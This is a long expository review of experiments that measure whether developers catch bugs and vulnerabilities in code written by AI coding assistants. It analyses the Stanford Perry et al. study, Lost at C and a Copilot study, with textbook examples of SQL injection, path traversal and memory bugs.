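# Experiments on how well developers find bugs and vulnerabilities in AI-generated code

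## What the experiments measure

Programmers now get much of their code from AI systems. A coding assistant suggests code, or answers questions with code, while a person does the programming. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and delivers a whole change with little step-by-step direction. Either way, somebody usually has to decide whether the code is good enough to use, and since 2022 researchers have run controlled experiments on how well people judge this. In some experiments, programmers write code with an assistant and the researchers score the code they submit. In others, participants read code with faults the researchers already know about, and the researchers count how many the participants find.

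### Code review and pull requests

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a change before it joins the project. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal review to 1976, when Fagan described inspection meetings with assigned roles. In some cases, these meetings caught up to 80% of errors before testing began. Most review today is much lighter. One or two colleagues read the change when they have time, through a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code from one branch of a project into another. The pull request shows the changed lines, the author's description, the discussion and the results of automated checks such as tests. Reviewers comment on particular lines and either approve the change or ask for revisions. The code is merged once the required reviews and checks are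 complete.

The experiments measure whether people find faults and mostly leave out the other purposes of code review, such as spreading knowledge through a team and keeping to coding standards.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug makes a program do something its author did not intend. One of the commonest is the off-by-one error, shown here in a short piece of C adapted from MITRE's *CWE-193*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses:

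```c
char filename[60];
for (i = 0; i <= 60; i++)
    filename[i] = next_character();
```

The array has 60 elements, numbered 0 to 59. The loop condition uses `<=` instead of `<`, so the loop runs 61 times and the last pass writes past the end of the array.

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) gives the official wording: a weakness that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, which in practice means leaked data, altered data or a system that stops working. The standard example is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the line below, modelled on an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, builds a query by gluing in whatever the user typed into a search box:

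```python
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND name = '" + search + "'"
```

This works for an ordinary search. But somebody who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user's items. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, which sends the typed text separately so that the database never treats it as part of the command.

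Bugs and vulnerabilities overlap. In C, the stray write in the first example can overwrite neighbouring memory, and MITRE lists running an attacker's code as a possible consequence. For a reviewer, the more useful difference is that bugs are often noticeable when the program runs, while vulnerabilities usually aren't. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) put six ordinary bugs and five vulnerabilities into some encryption code. Four of the bugs made the supplied tests fail, but none of the vulnerabilities did.

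### Writing experiments and review experiments

In a writing experiment, people produce code with or without an assistant, and researchers score the result. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example. The design is close to real work because participants phrase their own requests and decide what to keep. But the score combines how often the model makes a mistake with how often the person fails to catch it.

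The share of finished programs that contain a vulnerability doesn't separate how often the assistant errs from how often users miss its errors. If m is the share of the assistant's answers that contain a vulnerability, and u is the share of those that users let through, then the assistant leaves a vulnerability in m × u of the finished programs. This is 20% when m is 40% and u is 50%, but also when m is 20% and users catch nothing. The measured share also includes mistakes that people make themselves, with or without an assistant. Researchers can partly separate these sources by reviewing recordings of each session and deciding where every mistake came from, but this takes a lot of labour and some judgement.

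The two factors in this product may go out of date at different rates. The value of m for an assistant from 2022 is a poor guide to the tools of 2026. The value of u may last longer, because a programmer who has never heard of parameterized queries will probably not notice that one is missing, whichever model left it out. But u may also change, since better models presumably leave fewer and less obvious faults, and people who rarely notice a tool's mistakes may stop checking for them. An old writing experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether AI makes code less secure today, but better, though imperfect, evidence about how people treat code they did not write.

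Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, distinguish three ways to score code: experts read it, a language model judges it, or a program called a static analyser checks it against fixed rules. Expert reading is slow and raters disagree, a model can report problems that don't exist, and an analyser finds only what its rules cover. Because an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities, Egli and Balebako require code to pass functional tests before they assess its security. Other researchers put code that does not run in a separate category. These scoring choices can change a study's result. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found that tasks, datasets and measures varied so much that single results are hard to generalise.

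A review experiment measures only u in the arithmetic above, because the model's output doesn't vary. The researchers choose the code in advance, usually with seeded faults (bugs or vulnerabilities they added on purpose), and every participant reviews the same code. Any difference between groups then comes from the participants or from whatever the researchers varied around the code, such as a label stating that an AI wrote it.

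The researchers choose the faults, so they also choose how hard the task is. If reviewers caught 60% of the faults, that figure applies only to those faults, and easier ones would have raised it. Comparisons between groups reading the same code are more trustworthy than the percentages.

The task people are given also affects which vulnerabilities they find. Fulton and colleagues assigned 112 Python programmers to write the encryption code from scratch, read and comment on the faulty version, or repair that version. The repair group could run the tests and tended to focus on getting the code to run and pass. They identified a much narrower set of vulnerabilities than the readers, who could not run anything. Pull requests normally come with test results, so this is a reason for some caution about review experiments that omit them.

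### Scoring a reviewer's decisions

When a reviewer must accept or reject a piece of code, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | Right decision | False alarm |
| Code is wrong | False acceptance | Right decision |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong code that reviewers accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct code that they reject. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) calls accepting wrong code "over-compliance", rejecting correct code "under-compliance", and both kinds of right decision "appropriate compliance".

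An experiment needs to measure both how often reviewers accept faulty code and how often they reject correct code. A reviewer who rejects everything never accepts faulty code, but is useless because they reject correct code too. If all the code in an experiment is faulty, the data can't be used to distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who is merely suspicious.

Many experiments ask reviewers for comments, either with a verdict or instead of one. These experiments can report a detection rate, the share of known faults that a reviewer finds. Fulton and colleagues recorded whether each participant identified a fault and, separately, whether the proposed change would have fixed it. They also counted false alarms in individual comments, which were complaints about problems that did not exist.

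Experiments can measure whether a reviewer finds a fault or whether the reviewer rejects the code, and a study of AI reviewers suggests that the two results can differ widely. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. False alarms were also hard to identify. Of 27 rejections of patches that counted as correct, 18 pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix shared. People may behave differently from AI reviewers, but in experiments on either, "correct" often means only that the code matches a reference the researchers have chosen.

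Overconfidence means being surer that code is correct or secure than the results justify. To measure it, researchers ask participants how sure they are and compare the answers with their scores, since a confident person may be right. They can compare groups, to see whether participants with the AI assistant feel more confident while doing worse, or compare one person's answers, to see whether she is surer of the reviews she got right. The two comparisons can give different results for the same group.

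### Groups and sample sizes

In a between-subjects experiment, each participant works under only one condition; for example, one group has the assistant and another doesn't. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant works under every condition, for example by reviewing one change with an AI label and another with a human author's name on it. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because each reviewer's skill affects their results under both conditions, so differences in skill cancel out. But participants learn from the first task and tire by the last, and they may guess what the experiment is about when they see the label change. Varying the order of the conditions evens out the effects of learning and fatigue but doesn't stop participants from guessing the purpose.

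Several reviews by one person also provide less information than the same number by different people, because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other. The controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) measured issues found, time spent and confidence across 72 reviews by 29 developers. Its effective sample size is therefore between 29 and 72, and a sound analysis has to allow for this.

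Sample size matters most when an experiment finds nothing. Suppose 30 people review a faulty change, 15 with an AI label and 15 without, and about half of each group accepts it. The standard error of the difference between two shares is

√( p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ )

where p is the share who accept and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here it comes to about 0.18, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 36 percentage points either way. An observed difference of zero is therefore compatible with a label that makes reviewers far more careless, or far more careful. With 400 people, 200 to a group, the margin shrinks to about 10 points. A null result of that size rules out a large effect, though not one of five points.

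The margin is often wider than the headline number. An experiment needs to show some participants correct code to count false alarms. If half of the 400 see correct code, only the other 200 can wrongly accept faulty code, and the margin for false acceptances grows to about 14 points. Testing whether the label matters more for complicated code than for simple code divides the sample again and widens the margin further.

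Most experiments with developers have closer to 30 participants than 400, and Fulton and colleagues cite work showing that many earlier experiments were too small to detect even large effects reliably. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* is an exception with 385 participants, so its failure to find an effect of the AI label deserves more weight than the same finding from a classroom experiment. Statistically significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect, because the observed difference must be large to reach significance in a small group.

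### Instructions and participants

Telling people to think about security has an effect large enough to show even in a small sample. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes an experiment in which 20 computer science students built the registration function for a university social network. The researchers told half to store passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about the usability of a programming interface. Nobody in the second group stored the passwords securely. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, a follow-up that brought the total to 40 students, found that 14 of the 20 students told to store passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who were not told to.

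Prompting for security also made a difference when Naiakshina and colleagues asked 44 freelance developers to review insecure password-storage code. So an experiment that tells participants to think about security, as Perry and colleagues did by describing the problems as security-related, measures what people can do when they are looking for security flaws. They probably do worse in everyday review, when they are also thinking about design, naming and other work. A comparison between two groups can still be valid if both got the same instruction, but the absolute rates likely overstate how well developers do in everyday review.

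Knowing that one is in a study seems to matter less, at least for password storage. The same researchers posed as a company to hire freelancers for what looked like a regular job, and later recruited others openly for research. They found no significant difference in how securely the two groups worked, though they do not claim that this holds for every kind of task.

*The Price of Using Students* (2018) counted 1,752 participants in experiments from leading software engineering journals and found that only 139 of them (8%) were professionals. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the password studies, company developers produced more secure code than students or freelancers did, but the security prompt and the more helpful framework shifted all the groups in the same direction. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and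 Scanniello, 2025) found that 62 undergraduates did better than 42 professionals at fixing seeded bugs in a Pac-Man game. However, the students had just been trained in bug fixing and worked undisturbed on four bugs for 40 minutes, while the professionals had six bugs, 45 minutes and three staged interruptions.

Student samples are commonly treated as reliable for relative effects but not for absolute levels, which is justified only if the effect does not depend on skill. An assistant that misleads beginners might not harm an expert who recognises a bad suggestion at once, in which case the relative effect measured in students would not apply to experts either.

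Tasks are short and participants are students largely because professional developers' time is expensive and hard to get. Kamalı and colleagues say the main challenge for reviewers is understanding why a change exists and how it fits the surrounding code, and a snippet that someone can judge in 15 minutes leaves that challenge out. The direction in which this biases the results is unclear, because a real pull request is harder to understand than a snippet, but its reviewer may have known the project for years and can ask the author.

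## The 2022 Stanford experiment on security and confidence

Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh, of Stanford University, found that people with a coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. They first posted the paper in November 2022 and last revised it in December 2023. They scored some answers differently in the final version, which changed one of the results.

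### Participants and tasks

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth. Most were students at two large US universities, and a few were professional programmers from four companies. Each received a $30 gift card for a session of up to two hours. They did not need to know anything about security, but had to show they could read a simple loop. Some failed this test or quit, which left 47 participants. Of these, 33 had the assistant and 14 were in a control group without it. The researchers assigned people at random but gave the assistant to about two in three, because they also wanted to study how people used it.

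The assistant ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, a model that continues the code or text a user types. Participants entered prompts in a side window and copied the output they wanted into their editor. They could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's output varies between attempts. Both groups could search the web. The researchers logged every prompt and every copied answer, and recorded participants' screens.

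Five tasks counted towards the results:

| Task | Language | Security traps |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text with a shared key | Python | Weak ciphers; no way to detect tampering |
| Sign a message with a given key | Python | Predictable random numbers, which can expose the key |
| Open a file, but only inside the directory `/safedir` | Python | Paths that lead out of the directory |
| Add a name and an age to a database table | JavaScript | SQL injection |
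| Turn a number into text with commas, such as 7,000,000 | C | Writing past the end of an array; numbers too large for their type |

The researchers dropped a sixth task, displaying a user's input in a browser, because its wording was too vague.

In the file task, the assistant often returned code that worked roughly like this:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
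        return None
    return open(path)
```

The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes the check, but `..` means "go up one level", so the function opens a file outside the directory. A symlink, a file that points to another location, can also bypass the check. A secure answer works out where the path really leads, then checks that location.

### Results by task

Two of the researchers scored every answer by hand. The percentages in the final version correspond to these numbers of people:

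| Task | Group | Secure | Partly secure | Insecure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Assistant | 7 (21%) | 5 (15%) | 17 (52%) | 4 (12%) |
| | Control | 6 (43%) | 4 (29%) | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| Signing | Assistant | 1 (3%) | 20 (61%) | 0 | 12 (36%) |
| | Control | 3 (21%) | 9 (64%) | 0 | 2 (14%) |
| File access | Assistant | 4 (12%) | 4 (12%) | 24 (73%) | 1 (3%) |
| | Control | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) | 7 (50%) | 2 (14%) |
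| Database | Assistant | 12 (36%) | not used | 12 (36%) | 9 (27%) |
| | Control | 7 (50%) | not used | 3 (21%) | 4 (29%) |
| C | Assistant | 7 (21%) | 10 (30%) | 11 (33%) | 5 (15%) |
| | Control | 2 (14%) | 4 (29%) | 6 (43%) | 2 (14%) |

"Unclear" covers blank answers, code that did not run and code whose security the researchers could not determine. For the C task, "partly secure" combines three problems that the researchers list separately: integer overflows, unchecked return codes and inputs that crash the program.

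The result was clearest for encryption. About half the people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 people without it (p = 0.017, the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect). People with the assistant were also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as ones that swap each letter for another (p = 0.018).

On the signing task, one person with the assistant gave a secure answer, compared with three in the much smaller control group. Perry and colleagues report p = 0.039 for this difference, but the usual test is unreliable with only four secure answers in total. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about 0.07. For encryption it gives about 0.02, so that result remains significant. Most people in both groups fell into the middle column because they used a poor source of randomness. The assistant tended to pick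 libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure.

On the file task, people with the assistant were more likely to handle symlinks wrongly (p = 0.019), the only significant difference the researchers report for that task.

The database result contains a mistake. In the text of the final version, Perry and colleagues report that 36% of people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of controls (p = 0.041), but their table gives 21% of controls, or three people. The 7%, or one person, matches the table in their first version. Apparently they rescored two control answers as insecure and didn't update the sentence. A standard test for two proportions gives the published p-value of 0.041 if one control wrote vulnerable code, but about 0.3 if three did. The database task by itself is therefore weak evidence that the assistant did harm.

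On the C task, by contrast, people with the assistant did slightly better on security. They gave secure answers more often and insecure ones less often, though they were significantly more likely to introduce integer overflows. But none of their seven secure answers did what the task asked. Three didn't work at all, three printed the number instead of returning it, and one left out the commas. Simpler programs offer fewer chances to make a security mistake. The assistant also kept returning JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so this task is poor evidence about what happens when people accept machine-written C. *Lost at C*, by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, also found only a small effect on security when 58 students wrote C.

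### How strong the security result is

Across all five tasks combined, 19% of the answers from people with the assistant were secure, compared with 31% in the control group. Perry and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions, for each task and for all tasks together, to estimate how access to the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer after allowing for security classes, student status and years of programming.

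Testing five tasks separately makes a fluke more likely, so the researchers applied a correction that lowers the p-value needed for significance. None of the five effects meets the corrected threshold of 0.01, even for encryption, where p = 0.018. In the combined model, the coefficient for the assistant is −0.63, with p = 0.056. Since e^−0.63 is about 0.53, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer by this estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no effect. Never having taken a security class had almost the same estimated effect as having the assistant.

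The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant contributed several answers but the combined model has no term for the individual participant. The researchers also had to classify each answer as "secure" or "insecure" for the regression. They counted partly secure code as secure for encryption but as insecure for signing, because the problems differ in severity. Other choices would have changed the estimates.

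The abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" is therefore a little too strong. In a 2023 workshop abstract, Perry and colleagues wrote only "less secure". The estimates for four of the five tasks do suggest less secure code with the assistant, and the assistant more likely than not did some harm, but how much is very uncertain.

The main limitation is the small number of participants, and the unequal group sizes matter less. If half of each group gives secure answers, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 31 percentage points with groups of 33 and 14. Splitting the same 47 people evenly would have reduced it only to about 29. With 14 people in the control group, each person changes that group's result by about 7 points, which is why rescoring two database answers made such a difference.

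### Confidence and trust

After the programming session, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On every task, people with the assistant gave higher average ratings than controls. The November 2022 version has the averages split by whether the answer was in fact secure:

| Task | Assistant, secure answer | Assistant, insecure answer | Control, secure answer | Control, insecure answer |
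|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| File access | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Database | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

Among participants without the AI assistant, those who wrote secure code were more confident than those who wrote insecure code on all five tasks, though the difference was tiny on some. Among participants with the assistant, the reverse was true on three tasks. Confidence was therefore a weak indicator of security, especially for participants with the assistant.

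These averages need to be read with caution, partly because some are a single person's rating, such as the 5.00 for signing and the 2.00 for insecure database code in the control group. The researchers give no significance test for the averages and later rescored some of the answers. Most of the ratings lie between 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") and 4. People with the assistant were overconfident compared with the controls, but few groups of answers in the table had an average close to certainty.

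Participants with the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to produce secure code. On every task, those who submitted insecure answers trusted it more than those who submitted secure ones. In the final version of the paper, Perry and colleagues give averages of 4.0 and 1.5 respectively for the file task. Trust may have made people careless, but the researchers asked about it afterwards, and someone who had just caught the assistant making a mistake would have had both a better answer and a lower opinion of the assistant.

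### How people used the assistant

Participants copied the assistant's output most often on the database task, which used JavaScript, a language many of them did not know well. On that task, those without security experience copied 25% of its outputs, compared with 7% for those with experience. On the encryption task, the shares were 22% and 9%, respectively. Experience made almost no difference to copying on the signing and file tasks.

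Perry and colleagues also measured how far each submitted answer differed from the closest output the assistant had produced. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially, and they concluded that getting secure code may take informed editing. But a large difference could mean either that a person improved the assistant's code or that they ignored it and wrote something else, so the result is better evidence that pasting rarely produced a secure answer than that editing helped.

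Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, and 85% reworded a prompt at some point. About a third of prompts consisted largely of the assistant's previous output. One participant repeatedly fed the assistant's code back to it and so kept the signing library it had first suggested. Reusing output this way was common in prompts whose output participants accepted, but much less common when they then submitted a secure answer. Participants were more likely to accept the output of long prompts than of short ones (43% against 16%).

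Participants who changed the temperature were less likely to give insecure answers. On the encryption task, 20% of them did, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The rates were 50% and 81% on the file task, and 20% and 47% on the database task. About half the participants never changed the setting. Higher temperatures might have produced safer code, but participants chose the setting themselves, and those who changed it were probably more comfortable with programming tools or more willing to keep trying. Perry and colleagues mention both possibilities, which only an experiment that assigned temperatures at random could separate.

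### Failing to ask and failing to notice

People can end up with insecure code from an assistant because they don't ask for secure code or because they don't notice that the code they receive is insecure. The difference matters because a company can add a security instruction to every prompt much more easily than it can teach everyone to recognise a weak signature.

Only 1% of participants' prompts mentioned security, although the researchers had introduced the tasks as security-related. The paper reports that 4.3% of users wrote such prompts, which would match 2 of all 47 participants. Two of the 33 who had the assistant would be 6%. Professionals may be no different. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) observed 44 of them in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, and only two deliberately raised security with the assistant.

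Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, interprets the Stanford result to mean that if the person does not supply security requirements, the software ships with whatever security the tool provides by default. Andročec had two coding agents build 100 web applications with and without a paragraph of security requirements. Automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application when the paragraph was included. No people took part, and a scanner's report is not a confirmed vulnerability, but the test shows that asking for security can still change what current tools produce. The benefit varies, though. In another test, reported by SecurityBrief US, a simple instruction to follow security best practice improved results by only 1 to 8 percentage points.

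Asking for security was not enough in the Stanford experiment either. The file task included its security requirement in the question, and 24 of the 33 people with the assistant still gave insecure answers. One of them first received a function with no restriction, then told the assistant not to open files outside `/safedir`. The assistant added a check on how the path began, and the participant accepted it without seeing that it did not make the function secure.

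The two participants with the most programming experience also missed faults. One, with 44 years of experience, received signing code that lacked an import statement. This participant worked out from the error messages which library the code needed, wrote tests to check that signing worked, and submitted the code once it passed. The other, who had 48 years of experience and had taken a security class, received encryption code from the assistant that used a sound method but failed to return the authentication tag, the value that lets a recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary.

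Using the assistant may also have led people to miss information they would otherwise have found. Some participants who wrote secure solutions to the file task learned the right method while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less. A person reading a library's documentation might see a warning that never appears in generated code.

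The recordings confirm that the assistant was involved in many of the mistakes. On the file task, 73% of the group's answers had symlink mistakes involving the assistant, and 15% had symlink mistakes from other sources. These figures count only mistakes that reached the final code. The paper does not report how many vulnerable suggestions users saw and rejected, which is also needed to calculate u, the share of vulnerable suggestions that users let through.

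### Students and an old model

About 85% of the participants were students. Of the seven non-students, six had the assistant and one was in the control group, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant affects professionals differently. Security training was more evenly spread, with 10 of the 33 people with the assistant and 4 of the 14 controls having taken a security class. According to SoS-VO's *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, Srivastava said that participants lacked the skills to spot the vulnerabilities and that the findings were not a complete condemnation of code-generating systems.

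Codex-davinci-002 is long obsolete, and a current model would be unlikely to answer a request for C code with JavaScript. The model's age matters more for the percentages in the results table than for the examples of people accepting code because it ran or because it seemed to include the check they had asked for. Springer Nature Communities' *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* raises a separate objection, that studies built on small, artificial problems may not generalise to real software. This applies here too, since participants weren't working on a larger project and had nothing at stake in their jobs.

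### What later citations overstate

The most common way to overstate the experiment's result is to ignore how limited its participants and tasks were. Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* turned a result about one assistant and five short tasks into a general headline. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) says the result held for five tasks in three languages, which leaves out the exception for C. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes the participants as developers and uses the finding to introduce a larger claim, that assistants may be changing developers' habits of mind. A two-hour session with mostly students can't show a change in habits. Even Mousavi and colleagues, whose account is otherwise careful, write that 47 people used Codex, when only 33 had access to it.

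Other accounts misstate what the researchers measured. Stanford Electrical Engineering announced the study under a headline about "buggier" code, but the main result concerned vulnerabilities, and much of the insecure code worked. People with the assistant were less often correct on some tasks, such as the database task (52% against 64%). ITPro's *Developers more likely to introduce security vulnerabilities in code when using AI* gives 67% and 79% as the shares of people with and without the assistant who wrote correct and secure encryption code. Those are the shares who wrote correct code, whether or not it was secure. Only 21% and 43% wrote code that was both, so the article understated the gap.

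Perry and colleagues wrote that assistants may give inexperienced users "a false sense of security". Tech Monitor reported that the researchers had called users "delusional" about the quality of their code, but the milder wording fits the average confidence ratings much better, since they fell between neutral and mild agreement. SC Magazine quoted Perry as saying that developers should be concerned when they use these systems outside their expertise, and should double-check the output even when they are skilled at the task.

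## Two experiments that found little or no loss of security

Two other early writing experiments did not repeat the Stanford result. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues at New York University found that students with a coding assistant wrote severe bugs at about the same rate as students without one. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, found no significant difference on either of two problems. *Lost at C* is much stronger evidence because it tested whether any increase in severe bugs was small, while Asare and colleagues only failed to find a difference.

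### The linked-list experiment

Sandoval and colleagues recruited students from two software courses and an informal chat group. They randomly assigned the 105 who signed up to work with or without an assistant, but only 58 produced code to analyse, 29 in each group. Losing 45% of the sample after assignment weakens the comparison, since the students who gave up with an assistant may differ from those who gave up without one. Participants had two weeks to write a linked list in C and received $50. Half said it was their first in that language.

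A linked list is a chain of records, each holding the memory address of the next (a pointer). The students had to write 11 functions for a linked list of shopping items, including ones to add an item at a given position, remove duplicates and save the list to a file. C leaves memory management to the programmer, so a mistake in this kind of code can easily cause it to read or write the wrong memory.

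The assistant ran on code-cushman-001, a less powerful Codex model than the one used in the Stanford study. When a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second, it suggested a short completion in grey. The student could accept it or keep typing to ignore it.

Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all 58 programs together, without knowing which group each came from. They matched every bug to a category in MITRE's catalogue and called it severe if the category, or one it leads to, was among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The most common bug was failing to check for a null pointer (one that points to nothing). A third of the programs did not compile as a whole, so the researchers tested each function separately, using their own working versions of the other functions.

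They also had the model write the list by itself, and read five of the resulting programs. Adding up the published figures for the 11 functions gives these totals:

| | Without assistant | With assistant | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 169 | 226 | 55 |
| Severe bugs in them | 306 | 443 | 99 |
| Severe bugs per function | 1.81 | 1.96 | 1.80 |

The paper gives different totals (2.09, 2.21 and 2.02 bugs per function), which do not match its own rows. With either set of totals, the number of severe bugs per function was 6% to 8% higher in the assisted group, mostly because assisted students finished more of the difficult functions. If each function gets equal weight, the averages are 1.82 and 1.85.

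The researchers mainly measured bugs per line of code, averaged over students. The assisted group had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line. But bugs per line also fall when code gets longer without getting safer, and assisted students wrote an average of 281 lines, compared with 248 for unassisted students. The assisted students finished more of the assignment and handed in more severe bugs in total.

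### What the 10% bound means

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two groups are the same. Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Their test checks whether the data contradict the opposite assumption, that the assistant raises the rate of severe bugs by more than a chosen margin. A margin is necessary because, as *Through the looking glass* explains, only an infinite sample could show that two treatments are exactly equal.

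The margin here was 10%. If students without an assistant average 20 severe bugs in a program, the test is whether the data rule out an average above 22 in an assisted program of the same length. The data ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06), even though the observed rate was 22% lower with the assistant, because students varied so much. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that an increase of about 12% remains possible. The two results are therefore almost the same, but the second matters more in practice because people are more likely to use code that passes its tests.

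The bound is relative and applies to bugs per line, so it does not limit the total number of bugs in a finished program, which may be longer if an assistant helped write it. There is also no agreed margin for software security. Sandoval and colleagues took 10% from medical practice and published their data so that others could try different margins.

The abstract concludes that assistants do "not introduce new security risks", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Later researchers have also misread the bound. Mousavi and colleagues list the result as an increase of less than 10% in critical weaknesses, although the observed rate per line was lower with an assistant.

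In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) interprets the result more cautiously than before. He calls the assistant "basically security-neutral" in this task, but adds that "no worse than control" does not mean safe, since both groups wrote many bugs. He also notes that C is so hard to write safely that a high error rate in both groups could hide a difference between them, and that the result could differ for web applications.

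### Where the bugs came from

The researchers logged every suggestion and compared it with the assisted students' final code. They attributed 63% of the 564 bugs in that code to the students and 36% to the assistant, including bugs in suggestions that students had accepted and then altered. Students had written about 60% of the lines and the assistant about 34%, so the students' code and the assistant's code were about equally buggy.

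This attribution relies on matching text, and responsibility is sometimes shared. The assistant based its suggestions on the code already in the file, so it could repeat a student's mistake, and a student could retype a mistake after seeing it suggested. One memory bug shows both problems. Each list item needs its own copy of its name, but many students stored only a pointer to the original:

```c
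node->item_name = item_name;          /* unsafe: keeps the caller's pointer */
node->item_name = strdup(item_name);  /* safer: makes a new copy */
```

If the program later frees the original text, the first version leaves the list pointing at memory that may hold something else. The bug first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of the 24 assisted students whose final code contained it. One student received 20 suggestions containing the bug, accepted 10 and handed in a program with five instances. When students made the mistake first, the assistant usually suggested it later too.

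So the similar bug rates don't show that students were good at catching the assistant's mistakes. If people working alone and the assistant each make a mistake in 40% of cases, assisted code will be no worse than unassisted code even if nobody checks the suggestions. Something close to this seems to have happened in *Lost at C*, where the model alone produced 1.80 severe bugs per function and the students alone produced 1.81. The match is partly luck because the model wrote only five programs, but there is no sign that it was much worse than the students at this task.

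### The Copilot experiment

Asare and colleagues recruited 25 people, mostly graduate students at the University of Waterloo but including two professionals. Each participant solved two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, with an hour for each. The researchers varied the order and which problem participants solved with Copilot, and told everyone to write secure code. Nineteen participants had never used Copilot before.

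One problem was to write a sign-in function for a website, and the other was to carry out the transactions listed in a file and then rename the file. Two people checked every solution against a list of possible vulnerabilities, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions, including SQL injection and several memory errors. The security score is the percentage of the list that a solution avoided, so a sign-in function with two of the 11 vulnerabilities scores 81.8. Asare and colleagues analysed only solutions that compiled and passed a basic test.

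| Problem | Working solutions | Median score with Copilot | Median score without | Mean with Copilot | Mean without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 20 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 0.44 |
| Transactions | 18 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 0.36 |

The transactions problem was harder, taking people 43 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the sign-in function, and their solutions were less secure. Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with a hard problem stop thinking about security and settle for anything that works, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and say their experiment can't test it. They had not planned to compare an easy problem with a hard one, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

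Excluding the solutions that didn't work also complicates the comparison. The published averages and counts imply that 10 people with Copilot and eight without it produced a working solution to the transactions problem. If Copilot helped weaker programmers finish, more of them were scored in the Copilot group, and the scores understate any benefit from Copilot.

Later papers often leave out the uncertainty. Mousavi and colleagues, for example, write that Copilot improved security for complex problems, but the result is better described as weak evidence of a benefit on one problem.

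### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

An experiment can miss a real difference because its sample is too small or, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out, because the experiment is insensitive to such differences.

Asare and colleagues' sample was too small to give a bound like the one in *Lost at C*. Their published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for Copilot's effect of about 13 points worse to 5 points better on the sign-in problem, and 11 points worse to 25 points better on the transactions problem. At the pessimistic end, Copilot would add between one and two vulnerabilities to a typical solution. People without Copilot left about two in their sign-in functions, so the data cannot rule out an increase of more than half.

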